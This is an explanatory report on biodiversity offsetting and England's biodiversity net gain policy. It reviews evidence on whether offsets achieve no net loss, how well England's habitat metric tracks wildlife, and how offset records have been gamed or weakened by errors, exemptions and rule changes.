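In California, conservation banks sell credits to developers whose projects harm protected species. *Quantifying habitat losses and gains made by U.S. Species Conservation Banks* (Sonter, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) compared 59 of these banks, covering 15,350 hectares, with similar land elsewhere. Between 2001 and 2011, the banks prevented the loss of 62 hectares of natural habitat. But they also prevented 1,424 hectares of gains, because much less natural habitat returned inside the banks than on comparable land outside them. The banks therefore ended the decade with about 1,360 hectares less natural habitat than expected from the comparison.

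This result doesn't prove that the banks failed, although it looks perverse. Most don't explicitly aim for no net loss, and the study measured habitat rather than the species the banks exist to protect. For example, a bank that manages open ground for a burrowing animal might have good reason to stop shrubs from spreading.

American wetland banks did better on additionality. In a 2022 paper summarised by both zu Ermgassen and colleagues and Maron and colleagues, Inkinen, Coria and colleagues compared mitigation banks with banks that were planned but never built. This is a good control group because the people behind the unbuilt banks also wanted to sell credits. They found that most of the gains in wetland area were additional. Even so, the area that developers and banks established fell short of the area lost by an average of 1,600 acres (about 650 hectares) a year.

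An offset can be additional and still leave a net loss of area if it improves existing habitat instead of creating more. This appears to be common. Theis and Poesch (2022), in *Assessing conservation and mitigation banking practices and associated gains and losses*, reviewed 12,756 transactions by American conservation and mitigation banks and found that the banks increasingly relied on preserving, enhancing or rehabilitating ecosystems instead of creating new ones. For streams, they report that credits seldom added new area and that many transactions led to a net loss of area.

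### A mine on track to succeed

The best-documented success is Ambatovy, the largest mine in Madagascar. In 2022, Devenish and colleagues compared the forest the company protected with similar forest elsewhere. They concluded that the mine was on track for no net loss of forest, because its offsets would probably prevent as much deforestation as the mine had caused. The result deserves to be taken seriously because they used the same kind of statistical matching that showed no effect from avoided-loss offsets in Victoria.

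The difference lies mainly in how fast the forest would disappear without protection. Suppose a company clears 100 hectares of forest and fully protects 1,000 hectares that would otherwise shrink by 1% a year. The protection makes up for the clearing in about ten years. At the 0.13% rate that Gibbons reported for New South Wales, it would take about 80 years. Avoided-loss offsets can therefore work where people are rapidly clearing the surrounding forest and the company can keep them from clearing the land it protects.

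zu Ermgassen and colleagues warn against applying the result to government programmes. Ambatovy was a single, well-funded offset, and the company set it up partly to satisfy the environmental rules of its international lenders. It also used a method of calculating losses and gains designed for the local forest. A government programme has to process many applications with a standard method, often while trying to speed up planning decisions, and its regulators may lack the staff to check the results.

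Even if Ambatovy succeeds, the region will end up with less forest than before, because its offsets are measured against a baseline of continuing deforestation. No one could evaluate what happened to the many animals and plants that the company's biodiversity plan was meant to protect, some of which live nowhere else.

### How offsets compare with other conservation

Like offsets, many other conservation measures have modest effects. Maron and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which conservation measures of many kinds improved biodiversity in about two-thirds of cases, compared with what would have happened without them. They also cite estimates that protected areas prevented deforestation on about 10% of their land in Costa Rica over 37 years and 10.5% in Queensland over 30 years.

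By these figures, an avoided-loss offset that worked as well as the Queensland reserves would have to cover about 9.5 hectares to save one hectare over 30 years. The ratio in New South Wales was less than four to one. When a reserve saves less forest than its founders hoped, the public has spent money for a small benefit. An offset that saves too little does more harm, because a developer has already destroyed habitat that the offset should have replaced, and the government might have refused permission had it known.

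### Missing records and missing species

Several of these studies could not test directly for no net loss because the necessary records did not exist or were not public. Victoria's government recorded only the larger and more ecologically significant clearings, about a third of the total, and left the rest to local councils. Landowners with offsets had to submit annual reports, but nobody had to visit the site to check whether its condition score had changed. In New South Wales, Gibbons found no record of whether developers had met their permit conditions, and no data comparing predicted with actual improvements in vegetation.

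Records can be even scarcer in countries that researchers study less. *“Biodiversity Offsetting” in Uganda's Protected Areas* (2024) examined a forest offset connected with an electricity transmission project. The researchers asked the power company and the forestry authority for documents on the offset's design and received none. The environmental assessment they did obtain mentioned no study of the forest before the offset began, so there was no baseline for measuring later changes.

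The evaluations also cover short periods compared with the life of a forest. Victoria's covered ten years, long enough to detect clearing and some regrowth but not to show whether planted trees will mature. *Optimizing biodiversity offsetting for habitat succession and colonization dynamics* (Wells, 2026), a modelling study, found that delayed ecological responses and the accumulated effects of development can undermine offsets that appear to work in the short term. Modelling can't establish how often this happens, but the finding is a reason to be cautious about early successes.

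The largest gap in the evidence concerns wildlife. The studies in Victoria and Madagascar measured tree cover, and most American wetland studies measured area. The few studies in the 2019 review that counted animals had mixed results. Along the Hume Highway in New South Wales, nest boxes did not make up for the tree hollows that superb parrots and squirrel gliders had lost. Near Bath in England, brown long-eared bats used the roosts that developers had built for them, but common pipistrelles did not. At Sydney Olympic Park, one wetland species maintained its population after the developer replaced about a third of a hectare of habitat with nearly 6.5 hectares, a ratio of 19 to one.

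## Do higher scores mean more wildlife, and which habitats do the scores reward?

Land that scores higher on England's statutory biodiversity metric tends to have slightly more plant species, but researchers have not found that it has more birds, butterflies or ground-dwelling invertebrates. The metric also gives far more units for creating some habitats than others, and one common type of grassland makes up almost half of the area landowners have offered. Even a trustee who applied the metric honestly would face both problems. In the metric's favour, the rules that discourage people from creating rare habitats also make those habitats expensive to destroy.

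### Testing the score against wildlife

*England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity* (Marshall, Wade and colleagues, 2024) looked for links between habitat scores and years of wildlife survey records at 24 sites. The sites included grassland, wetland, woodland, heath and cropland, and most were nature reserves or had other strong protection. The researchers scored the habitats by the official method, and the scores covered the metric's full range, from 2 to 24 units per hectare.

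The plant results were the most encouraging. Across about 1,000 small plots, each extra unit per hectare went with about 1% more plant species. At that rate, a plot on the highest-scoring land would have about a quarter more species than one on the lowest-scoring land (1.01²² ≈ 1.24), although the highest-scoring land has twelve times as many units per hectare. The plants on higher-scoring land were also somewhat rarer nationally and had declined more. Some of that link is built into the metric, because a habitat's distinctiveness score already reflects its rarity and level of protection. The number of threatened plant species in a plot showed no link with the score.

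For birds and butterflies, Marshall and colleagues found no link between the scores and any of five measures, including the numbers of species, individuals and threatened species.

Birds use many fields, so one field's score may be a poor guide to them. Beetles and spiders travel less and should respond more to the field they live in. For *A globally influential area-condition metric is a poor proxy for invertebrate biodiversity* (2025), Duffus, Atkins and colleagues sank cups into the ground in 36 parcels of grassland and arable land in Oxfordshire, Buckinghamshire and Gloucestershire and collected the animals that fell in. In 2022 they identified the ground beetles to species, and in 2023 they used DNA to identify a wider range of animals.

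They found no reliable link between a parcel's score per hectare and either the number of animals or the number of species. The strongest evidence of a link was for the number of animals caught in May 2023, but a pattern at least that strong would appear by chance about 6% of the time if there were no real link. That pattern had disappeared by August. The traps caught seven nationally scarce species, which turned up about as often on poor, low-distinctiveness land as on the best land.

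| Group | Sample | Link with the score per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | About 1,000 plots at 23 sites | About 1% more species per unit; species slightly rarer |
| Butterflies | 13 sites, five years of records | None detected |
| Birds | Eight sites, five years of records | None detected |
| Ground invertebrates | 36 parcels, surveyed in 2022 or 2023 | None detected |

The studies of animals were too small to rule out a weak link with the scores. Marshall and colleagues note that their bird results pointed in the expected direction and might have become clear with more sites. Duffus and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reliably detect a small effect, but they argue that planners apply the metric one site at a time, so any differences it captures should be apparent even in a small selection of sites. This argument is strong for individual planning decisions but weaker for national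 totals, because a slight average link could still mean that more units bring more insects overall.

In a 2022 study that Marshall and colleagues summarise, Hawkins and colleagues tested an older version of the metric in southern England and found no consistent relationship between a habitat's scores and the number of conservation-priority species recorded there.

These studies compare different places. To learn how a net gain policy affects wildlife, researchers would have to follow the same sites while their owners raised the scores. If the plant result also held when a single site's score rose, a 10% gain on land scoring 12 units per hectare would bring about 1% more plant species. Marshall and colleagues conclude that the policy is likely to produce small gains for plants and negligible ones for birds and butterflies unless developers also do conservation work aimed at particular species.

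### What the checklist leaves out

Some of the mismatch comes from features that matter to wildlife but earn no points. The Broadbalk experiment at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station, includes wheat that has had no herbicide since 1968. Its plots were the only ones in Marshall and colleagues' study with more than one plant species on the Red List of threatened species. The plants there include shepherd's needle and corn buttercup, which once grew among crops as weeds. Under the metric, a cereal field is worth two units per hectare however the farmer manages it, so a developer who built on a field like this would have to make up for no more units than if the field had been sprayed every year.

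Other features lower a field's score even though they help animals. Assessors mark grassland down if scattered scrub, bare ground or certain undesirable plants cover more than 5% of it. Marshall and colleagues trace some of these criteria to an older scheme for assessing farmland. The undesirable plants include creeping thistle and stinging nettle, which farmers dislike because they reduce the grazing, but which feed pollinators and other insects. Bare ground and scrub also support distinctive communities of invertebrates. An owner who removes these features may therefore raise a field's score and leave it with fewer insects.

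A site's surroundings also matter. A small meadow that links two larger ones may be more valuable than an identical meadow surrounded by roads, because animals can move through it. An earlier version of the metric had a multiplier for connectivity, but Natural England, the government's conservation agency, removed it because users found it hard to apply.

Counting species directly would avoid some of these errors but would cost much more. In 2023 alone, Duffus and colleagues analysed 252 trap catches from 22 parcels. They could match only about half of the groups they distinguished by DNA to a species. The mix of animals also changed between May, June and August, so a single visit would have given an incomplete record. They recommend using species surveys alongside the metric, which seems more realistic than replacing it.

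### When experts disagree about a field

A score is less useful if two competent people get different answers from the same field. Little published evidence shows how often this happens with the English metric. In *Exploring the ecological outcomes of mandatory Biodiversity Net Gain*, zu Ermgassen, Marsh and colleagues (2021) examined assessments from six councils that adopted the policy before it became compulsory. Rampling, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2023) extended that work in *Achieving biodiversity net gain by addressing governance gaps underpinning ecological compensation policies*. They reported that the earlier study found many differences, even among experts, in how people classified habitats and their condition. They did not quantify the disagreement, but the metric's formula shows how much a single judgement can matter.

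An ecologist who visits the builder's four-hectare meadow in June might find a rich mix of flowers and record a lowland meadow in moderate condition, worth 64 units. A second ecologist who arrives after the hay cut might miss several of the plants and record other neutral grassland in moderate condition. The meadow would then be worth 32 units (4 × 4 × 2), and the builder would have to deliver 35.2 units instead of 70.4. The second classification would also make the meadow easier to replace, because other neutral grassland is only a medium-distinctiveness habitat.

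Judgements about condition can have a similar effect. Raising a habitat's rating from poor to moderate doubles its units, and raising it from moderate to good increases them by 50%. An honest disagreement about condition can therefore change the units by several times the 10% gain a developer is trying to show.

### Which habitats earn units

Even if every assessor agreed, the metric would reward some kinds of habitat creation more than others. Miles and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for cropland and modified grassland in poor condition. Modified grassland is the species-poor grass typical of intensively grazed pasture. Together, these two habitats made up 53% of the land before development in a sample from the six early councils.

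The researchers calculated how many units one hectare of each of 131 possible outcomes would produce. An outcome was a habitat type in a particular condition, such as mixed scrub in moderate condition. The outcomes covered 46 types of woodland, wetland, scrub and grassland. The researchers left out any that would take more than 30 years to reach, because the policy requires people to maintain the habitat for 30 years.

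Of the 131 outcomes, 54 (41%) scored lower than the cropland they replaced, and 45 (34%) scored lower when they replaced modified grassland. Overall, Miles and colleagues say, almost half of the possible conversions failed to bring a gain. Woodlands and wetlands were the most likely to lose units, while grassland and scrub usually gained them. Lowland mixed deciduous woodland, which supports many birds and invertebrates, lost units in every condition from poor to good when it replaced cropland.

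Both starting habitats are worth two units per hectare. Pasture probably did better because turning it into richer grassland counts as improving an existing habitat, which the risk multipliers penalise less than creating a new one.

The multipliers for difficulty and delay caused nearly all the losses. Without them, 49 of the 54 losing conversions from cropland would have gained units, as would 42 of the 45 from modified grassland. The habitats therefore usually score well before the multipliers reduce their scores for being slow or hard to create. This discount is reasonable because a promised habitat may fail, but a landowner choosing what to create sees only the reduced score.

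When Miles and colleagues assumed a landowner began work one year before selling the units, 31.5% of the losing conversions from cropland became gains. A year of delay lowers a habitat's score by only 3.5%, so these conversions must already have been close to breaking even. With a five-year head start, 55.5% became gains. Woodland and wetland still did worse than grassland and scrub, and a landowner who starts early must pay for several years of work before knowing whether anyone will buy the units.

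Whether the metric favours the wrong habitats depends partly on which official goal one uses:

- Habitats of high or very high distinctiveness were less common among the conversions from cropland that gained units than among those that lost them.
- Habitats on the legal list of national priorities showed no statistically significant difference.
- Habitats that count towards England's target of 500,000 hectares of wildlife-rich land by 2042 were slightly more common among the gains, since the target includes good-quality examples of ordinary habitats.

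The metric therefore supports the national target but discourages the rarest habitats.

Miles and colleagues had no public data on prices or costs, so their results are about units, not profits. A rare woodland unit may sell for much more than a grassland unit, which could make up for some of the difference. But someone who turns cropland into a lower-scoring habitat has no gain to sell.

### What landowners have offered

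Developers who cannot create enough habitat on their own sites can buy units from landowners elsewhere, and early records from this market show a similar pattern. In *Early outcomes of England's new biodiversity offset market*, Duffus, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2026) examined the 84 projects that landowners had registered by the end of May 2025, after 16 months of mandatory BNG. The projects covered about 2,800 hectares, most of it former cropland or modified grassland.

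Other neutral grassland made up 44% of the planned area, and landowners promised to bring about three-quarters of it into good condition. Mixed scrub came next at 13%, then lowland meadow at 11%. The table shows how much of each broad habitat landowners planned to provide, and how much that habitat's total area would grow.

| Broad habitat | Share of planned area | Net increase in area |
|---|---|---|
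| Grassland | 65% | 553 ha |
| Heathland and scrub | 15% | 379 ha |
| Woodland | 13% | 116 ha |
| Wetland | 4% | 1 ha |

The figures for woodland and wetland are low in the last column because most of those projects would improve existing habitat. Improving woodland can be worthwhile, as most British woodland is in poor condition, but it does little to meet the government's aim of having more woodland. Even within the popular categories, landowners chose a narrow range of habitats. They offered only about one hectare of new calcareous grassland, the flower-rich turf that grows on chalk and limestone.

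The metric probably contributed to this pattern, since other neutral grassland and mixed scrub are among the habitats that earn the most units on cropland. But landowners have other reasons to choose grassland. It is relatively easy to create, and grazing it can help them keep the tax advantages of farmland. The register doesn't record why landowners chose each habitat, so it can't show how much each of these factors mattered.

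The 44% figure makes the result look worse for conservation than it is. The offsets add neutral grassland and lowland meadow, which are under-represented in England's protected areas. Landowners offered over 300 hectares of lowland meadow, a habitat of very high distinctiveness. The problem is the lack of variety, because species that need other habitats, such as wet woodland, don't benefit from more meadow.

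These are plans, and developers had bought only about 2% of the registered area by May 2025. *Early outcomes of England's new biodiversity offset market*, a summary for the Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery, warns that land could go back to farming if nobody buys its units. Most biodiversity units do not pass through this market. In a sample of 152 early projects, Rampling and colleagues found that developers planned to deliver over 90% of units on their own sites. Grassland was the leading habitat there too, with "other neutral grassland" in moderate condition providing 23% of the units.

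### Credits for removing a dam

The different measure used for American stream credits can favour one kind of work. A company that restores streams can earn credits by removing a dam or other barrier that stops fish from moving. *What makes a bank a bank* (Theis and Poesch, 2024) compared 26 American banks that sell credits for freshwater species and habitats, and found two general approaches: removing barriers and restoring whole freshwater communities. It concluded that the barrier-removal method risks giving credit for too large an area.

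Miles and colleagues explain that the rules let a bank that removes a barrier claim credit for all the stream the removal affects, not only the part near the barrier. Suppose a company takes out a small dam and reconnects ten kilometres of stream. It could earn credits for all ten after a few weeks of work at one spot. A competitor that spends years replanting the banks of a damaged stream might improve half a kilometre and earn far less, even if replanting did more for that stream than removing a dam would have.

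Removing a dam can be the best way to help a river, especially if the dam keeps fish from reaching the places where they breed. Ohman, Harris and Crowley's *How Many Stream Credits are Just Right for an Inland Dam Removal* notes that coastal states pioneered credits for dam removal to help fish that migrate between the sea and fresh water. The paper looks at an inland dam in Ohio, where it is less clear how many credits removal deserves. The Nature Conservancy's *2017 Stream Barrier Removal and Mitigation Report* also lists challenges with awarding these credits, including the large quantity of credits and the question of what length of stream to count.

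Generous credits can also weaken developers' incentive to avoid harm. Theis and Poesch warn that developers may have a reason to ignore the mitigation hierarchy when credits are available on a large scale. If one dam removal supplies enough credits for many projects, a developer who could have moved a road away from a stream may find it simpler to buy credits instead.

### The price of destroying something rare

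England's risk multipliers strengthen the incentive to avoid harm, because replacing one hectare of felled woodland can take nearly nine hectares of planting. Miles and colleagues conclude that the metric works well as a deterrent, even though it also discourages people from creating the same habitats.

The available evidence fits that view. Rampling and colleagues found that most of the 152 projects in their sample were on cropland and modified grassland. *New Study Assesses the Impacts of Biodiversity Net Gain in England*, a summary by CIEEM, the professional body for ecologists, reports the same pattern in the 2021 study by zu Ermgassen and colleagues. In the off-site market, Duffus and colleagues found little demand for units of high- or very-high-distinctiveness habitat, which developers would usually have to buy if they were destroying such habitat.

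This evidence makes a deterrent effect plausible but does not show how large it is. Much of England is farmland, so developers would often build on fields even without a metric, and other laws already protect many rare habitats. Low demand for rare units could also reflect how few units of any kind had been sold. A stronger test would compare similar sites before and after the policy began, or in places with and without it. The software trial that Maron and colleagues describe comes closer, because developers changed their plans after seeing how much compensation each layout would need.

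The deterrent also protects only habitats that the metric scores highly. It gives a developer no more reason to avoid a field full of rare arable flowers than a field of sprayed wheat, and very little reason to avoid a low-scoring pasture rich in beetles. The policy steers construction towards low-scoring land, so it may protect ancient meadows and still harm wildlife that the score misses.

A developer can also replace a large area of habitat with a much smaller one. Suppose a developer owns ten hectares of wheat, worth 20 units, and needs 22 for a 10% gain. Good-condition neutral grassland is worth 8.4 units per hectare if it takes ten years to mature, so about 2.6 hectares would be enough. The developer could build on the other 7.4 hectares and report a net gain. In the 2021 study, Rampling and colleagues found that developments followed this pattern, promising 20% more units while reducing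 the area of green space by 34%.

This can be a good exchange, since intensively farmed wheat supports little wildlife and a flower-rich grassland may support much more. But that depends on whether the score accurately reflects the difference between them and whether the grassland reaches the promised condition. The Royal Society's *Ecological implications of nature offset markets in England* (2025) warns that the current approach may produce habitats that are smaller, less diverse and in worse condition than those that developers destroy. It recommends that future evaluations check whether this happens.

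Simply removing the multipliers would make new woodland more attractive to landowners, but it would also let a developer fell an established wood and replace it with a much smaller area of saplings. Miles and colleagues instead propose relaxing the difficulty multiplier only where a site has the right conditions and the people doing the work have the right expertise. A farmer on chalk soil could then earn more from creating chalk grassland, while a developer who destroyed such grassland would still have to provide a much larger area in return. They suggest subsidies or direct public funding for habitats that remain unprofitable.

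## How have the numbers been gamed?

Offset records have often looked better than the actual results, but few documented cases are proven fraud. More often, officials set generous assumptions, consultants filled in spreadsheets carelessly, or developers made promises that nobody checked. Governments have also narrowed the rules, which is lawful even when it leaves more damage uncompensated.

The builder with the four-hectare hay meadow shows how these problems differ. It is fraud if the builder's consultant knowingly records the meadow as ryegrass, and legal exploitation if the consultant relies on an official assumption that both consultant and builder know is too generous. Accidentally leaving a corner of the field out of the spreadsheet is an error, and promising a new meadow but never sowing it is non-delivery. All four leave the district with less meadow than the records show, and a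 reader often can't tell from the records alone which one happened.

### Assuming a steep decline

An avoided-loss offset earns more credit the faster its habitat would supposedly have disappeared. Suppose a landowner protects 1,000 hectares of woodland for 20 years. The credit is the area that would have gone in that time without protection:

credit = 1,000 × (1 − (1 − r)²⁰), where r is the share of the woodland lost each year

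| Yearly loss without protection | Woodland left after 20 years | Credit for protecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 668 ha | 332 ha |
| 0.5% | 905 ha | 95 ha |
| 0.2% | 961 ha | 39 ha |
| 0.13% | 974 ha | 26 ha |

If officials assume a loss of 2% a year when the true rate is 0.2%, the landowner can sell 332 hectares of credit for saving 39. A developer who buys the credit can then clear 332 hectares, 293 of them without real compensation. At the true rate, the landowner would have to protect nearly 8,500 hectares to earn the same credit.

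The 0.5% and 0.13% rates come from Gibbons, who gave them as the assumed and actual rates for New South Wales. Over 20 years, the state's assumption would produce almost four times as much credit as the actual rate would. A developer who used the official rate broke no rule. Fraud would also be hard to prove where applicants supply their own estimates, because an honest forecast can turn out wrong if a new road or a rise in beef prices changes the risk. Sellers of carbon credits for protecting forests face the same temptation to exaggerate the risk.

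The assumed trend in biodiversity can decide whether a whole programme appears to succeed. Bull, Gordon and colleagues (2014), in *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions*, built two models to test this. The simpler one simulated an imaginary region over 100 years while its biodiversity fell, stayed stable or rose. The other simulated native grassland west of Melbourne as the city expanded.

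When the researchers compared the outcome with a future without development, offsets could achieve no net loss only where biodiversity was already declining. There, managers keep the offset sites in good condition while unmanaged land gets worse, so a region with development and offsets can end up better off than one left alone. Where biodiversity was stable or rising, preventing development was better. When the researchers compared the outcome with a fixed starting point instead, offsets were less likely to succeed where biodiversity was falling.

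An official who assumes that habitat would decline anyway can more easily claim no net loss. That assumption can be correct. Bull and colleagues explain that Melbourne's remnant grasslands would keep deteriorating without any further building, partly because of invasive plants, so paying someone to manage them can bring a real gain. The choice of boundary can also make the result look better. In the models, offsets sometimes achieved no net loss when only the development and offset sites were counted, but not across the entire region.

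England largely avoids the problem by measuring gains from a fixed starting point. Rampling and colleagues argue that this makes its gains more likely to be additional than those from Australia's avoided-loss offsets. But a fixed starting point also makes the first survey of a site more important, because every later figure depends on it.

### Recording too little habitat

A developer usually pays the consultant who surveys the site, and a lower score means fewer units to replace. Rampling and colleagues note that developers can save money by underestimating the damage they will do, and that councils rarely have the expertise to challenge a consultant's report. But a single low score doesn't prove that anyone lied, because ecologists can honestly disagree about how to score a field.

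A cruder method is to destroy the habitat before the surveyor arrives. To prevent this, the Environment Act 2021, which created biodiversity net gain, requires the developer to use the site's value before the damage if someone degraded the land on or after 30 January 2020 without planning permission for the work. The rule depends on evidence of what used to be there. An old aerial photograph can show that an owner has felled a wood, but it probably won't show that a sprayed meadow once had orchids.

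Some landowners avoid the score by clearing land without telling anyone. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office concluded in *Offsetting Native Vegetation Loss on Private Land* (2022) that the state was not meeting its no-net-loss objective for private land. Shepparton News reports the auditor's estimate that private properties lose about 10,380 habitat hectares of native vegetation each year, partly because of illegal clearing. The physical area must be larger, because a hectare of imperfect vegetation counts as less than one habitat hectare.

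According to The New Daily's *Victoria tops list for land clearing* (2022), the auditor found that councils were not making sure clearing was either permitted or exempt. They lacked staff, money and knowledge. The state environment department accepted all five of the auditor's recommendations, some only in principle, though its secretary said the findings had scientific and practical limitations.

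Mistakes can have the same effect as deception. Rampling and colleagues checked their 152 English projects for one basic error, a mismatch between the site's total area before and after development. The two figures should agree to within a hundredth of a hectare, because development doesn't change the size of a site. In 21% of the projects, they differed by at least 10%. Councils had already accepted just over half of these applications and were still reviewing the rest.

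If a developer leaves a tenth of a uniform site out of the "before" total, the required score falls to 99% of the site's true starting value (0.9 × 1.1), which eliminates the required 10% gain. The errors appeared in 17% of projects that used version 2.0 of the metric and 39% of those that used the later version 3.1.

Even so, the errors look more like carelessness than cheating. Some projects left out a total of 14.9 hectares from the "before" side, which helps the developer. Others left out the same total from the "after" side, which reduces the gain the developer can claim, or makes no difference if the missing land is concrete. If developers had used the error to cheat, far more land should have been missing from the "before" side than from the "after" side. The check can't rule out individual cases of cheating, and it wouldn't detect a consultant who measured the field correctly but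 graded it too low.

### Credit for land that already had protection

A developer can also pay to protect land that the law already protects. In Uganda, the electricity company paid for a power line's offset inside the Gangu forest reserve. According to *“Biodiversity Offsetting” in Uganda's Protected Areas*, the line's builders had cleared about 27 hectares in seven reserves, and the offset was to restore 200 hectares of degraded forest. But Gangu already had the strictest of the three protection levels for Uganda's forest reserves, and the National Forestry Authority was already required to manage it.

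The government had already promised what the company paid for, but loggers, charcoal burners and farmers had badly damaged the reserve, and most of the authority's public funding went on salaries. The offset money paid for planting trees, marking the boundary and increasing patrols. Eight years later, the area of tropical high forest had grown by 21%.

The payment may therefore have achieved something that legal protection alone had not. But the researchers did not assess additionality, because nobody had studied the forest beforehand. They also describe the risk of cost-shifting, in which offset money replaces funding a government had already committed to conservation. If a ministry cuts a reserve's budget by the amount a power company pays, the trees may grow just as well, but the company's payment has not compensated for any of the damage it was meant to offset.

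The same concern applies to work that a company already has to do. After the 2022 New South Wales audit, *Damning Auditor-General's report*, from the campaign group Nature Conservation Council, called for offsets to exclude mine rehabilitation and to be additional to existing legal duties. If a mining company must restore its pit, counting that work as an offset for another site gives the company credit for something the law already requires.

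Double counting uses one gain to offset two losses. Suppose the farmer sells the worn-out pasture's new units to the builder, then sells the same units to a road company. Each buyer's paperwork would look correct, and only a record of both sales would expose the problem. England requires developers to use a public register for off-site gains. Rampling and colleagues say this should in theory help prevent double counting, but the register they describe does not cover habitat on the development site itself.

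Victoria's auditors rated the state's offset register amber for accuracy and red for completeness. According to The New Daily, they also found no quality checks to confirm that the recorded information was correct. These gaps would make it harder for officials to find out whether anyone had sold a credit twice, though they don't show that anyone did.

*Effectiveness of the Biodiversity Offsets Scheme* (2022), by the Audit Office of New South Wales, examined a larger market with similar weaknesses. RenewEconomy's *Failure by almost every measure* reports that the auditors had concerns about the scheme's integrity and transparency and judged its effectiveness so far to be limited. The Nature Conservation Council says they also found no clear strategy for assessing whether the scheme was achieving its purpose. The state could therefore keep approving trades without learning whether they worked.

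### Replacing one habitat with a different one

An offset can be real, additional and properly recorded, yet fail to replace what was lost. At Gangu, nobody tried to match the species or structure of the forest that the power line destroyed. The aim was to plant native species, but the planting list included *Cedrela odorata*, a tree from tropical America.

The researchers conclude that the project did not meet the requirements of an offset and that its backers should have called it ecological compensation. The project may still have been worthwhile. The cleared reserves were degraded, with small trees merging into bushes, so 200 hectares of recovering forest could be better for wildlife than the 27 hectares it replaced. But calling it an offset implies that somebody had matched the gain to the loss.

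Many mismatches between lost and replacement habitat are legal. *The politics of influence in biodiversity offsetting* (Barral, Ghosh and Corbera, 2025), a review of research on how interest groups shape offset policies, reports a recent trend towards looser rules on how closely a gain must resemble the loss. In New South Wales, "variation rules" let a developer substitute another habitat when the matching one is hard to find. The Nature Conservation Council asked for strict like-for-like offsets with no such rules.

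A shortage of matching habitat may be a sign that the habitat is too rare to lose, but a variation rule allows a project to go ahead even when the developer cannot find a matching replacement for the last patch of a woodland type. Supporters of flexible rules can argue that matching habitat is sometimes not for sale, and that a good substitute is better than an endless search.

### Promises that nobody checks

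An accurate survey and a well-matched offset are of little use if the developer never does the work. In Bull and colleagues' models, uncertainty about compliance affected the outcome more than uncertainty about the underlying trend in biodiversity.

Rampling and colleagues estimated that 27% of the biodiversity units in their sample from England were at high risk of never appearing. They assumed that developers would plant the habitats they had promised on their own sites, but that new habitats would stay in poor condition and existing ones would not improve. They had not observed these failures. Their assumptions put 1,714 units at risk, or about 37% of the units that developers had promised to create or enhance on site.

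The researchers had several reasons for this pessimism. No national register covered habitats on development sites, and most councils had no ecologist of their own. Government guidance told councils to take enforcement action only for "serious harm to a local public amenity", and a patchy meadow behind a housing estate is unlikely to qualify. Residents and their dogs may trample the meadow, and some residents may ask for it to be mown. The estate's management company may know how to cut lawns but not how to keep wildflowers alive.

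Developers in the sample had promised 23.5% more units than their sites held before. In the worst case, where none of the units at risk appeared, that increase would become a net loss. The sample predates the compulsory scheme. The estimate shows how much of the promised gain depended on good maintenance, but finding out how much developers delivered would require visits to finished sites.

One possible remedy is to replace the units at risk with off-site habitat, where the legal arrangements are firmer. Rampling and colleagues calculate that this would require another 441 hectares of offsets for their sample, on top of the 127 already needed. However, residents would then have less wildlife near their homes, and easier access to green space is one of the policy's aims.

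*One in seven environmental offsets fails compliance, audit reveals* (2026), a news report, describes an Australian federal audit of offset and land-clearing conditions at 222 projects. Officials identified 32 as potentially non-compliant and took enforcement action against 13. The breaches ranged from administrative lapses to failing to secure the required credits, so some of the 32 may not involve missing habitat. The government has not released the full audit.

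A developer can also meet every permit requirement and still fail to offset the damage. Nest boxes along the Hume Highway did not make up for the lost tree hollows, but an inspector who only counted the boxes could have recorded full compliance. Regulators can detect this kind of failure only if they also count the animals the boxes are supposed to help.

### Claiming an exemption

In England, the simplest way to avoid the metric is to claim that it doesn't apply. A "de minimis" exemption covers projects that affect less than 25 square metres of habitat, provided none of it is priority habitat (a type on the government's list of conservation priorities). CIEEM's *Biodiversity Net Gain Exemptions* (2026), a joint letter to the environment secretary from professional bodies and companies, explains that applicants only have to state that they believe they are exempt and don't have to provide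 evidence.

*BNG in Small Developments* (Dickie, Couchman and Beattie, 2025), a report commissioned by the Lifescape Project, analyses planning data from the first year of the mandatory scheme. It estimates that 87% of about 102,000 applications were exempt. Many of these were small, so the exempt share of land was lower. The approved projects that had to deliver a net gain covered about half the area the policy would have covered without exemptions.

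The suspicious claims come from large sites. About 40% of applications for sites larger than half a hectare claimed the de minimis exemption, whose limit of 25 square metres is only 0.5% of a half-hectare site. Some of these claims could be honest, for example if a company replaces a warehouse on its own concrete yard, but Dickie and colleagues find it implausible that such cases explain more than a tiny number of them.

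The signatories of the CIEEM letter call this "widespread evasion". Dickie and colleagues see a widespread failure to comply, but say that misunderstanding, poor monitoring or deliberate misuse could be the cause. They had no data on how many claims councils had accepted. The evidence justifies checking claims on large sites, but it doesn't show how many applicants were dishonest.

In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the government was assessing reports that the exemption was being abused. Parallel Parliament's *Biodiversity* (2026) records the minister's reply that the government would announce in its forthcoming consultation response whether the exemption would change. When new rules took effect that August, CIEEM's *New BNG exemptions come into force amid mounting criticism of evidence base* (2026) still listed the exemption as a concern.

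### Changing the rules

Interest groups can also lobby to change what the law requires. According to Barral and colleagues, they mainly try to influence which kinds of damage need compensation and which actions count as compliance. Many countries treat projects below a certain size differently to reduce paperwork, and industry and environmental groups lobby to move these thresholds up or down. Companies also seek exemptions for their own sectors by arguing that their work is in the public interest.

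Environmental groups sue for stronger protection, and industry groups sue for weaker rules. In the United States, the trade association for offset sellers has lobbied for more consistent rules, since uncertainty makes credits harder to sell. Political change also affects policy. The US Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a net gain policy in 2016 and withdrew it soon after the presidency changed hands. Barral and colleagues argue that governments should listen to these groups without letting narrow private interests outweigh the public's, though they acknowledge that negotiations behind closed doors are hard to study.

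England changed its rules on 6 August 2026. Defra's *Biodiversity Net Gain* (2026) lists four changes:

- Developments of up to 0.2 hectares are exempt unless they harm priority habitat on the site.
- Temporary developments are exempt, on the same condition, if the developer restores the land within five years.
- Minor developments that still need a net gain can buy it off site without first trying to provide it on site.
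- Small self-build and custom-build housing projects lose their separate exemption.

The government consulted on a limit of 0.1 hectares and then doubled it, according to a briefing from CIAT, the professional body for architectural technologists. Defra's reason is that the rules burden the smallest developers and that councils should concentrate on larger projects, where more nature is at stake. It adds that exempt projects must still comply with other environmental laws, and planners should refuse permission if a developer can't avoid, reduce or compensate for significant harm.

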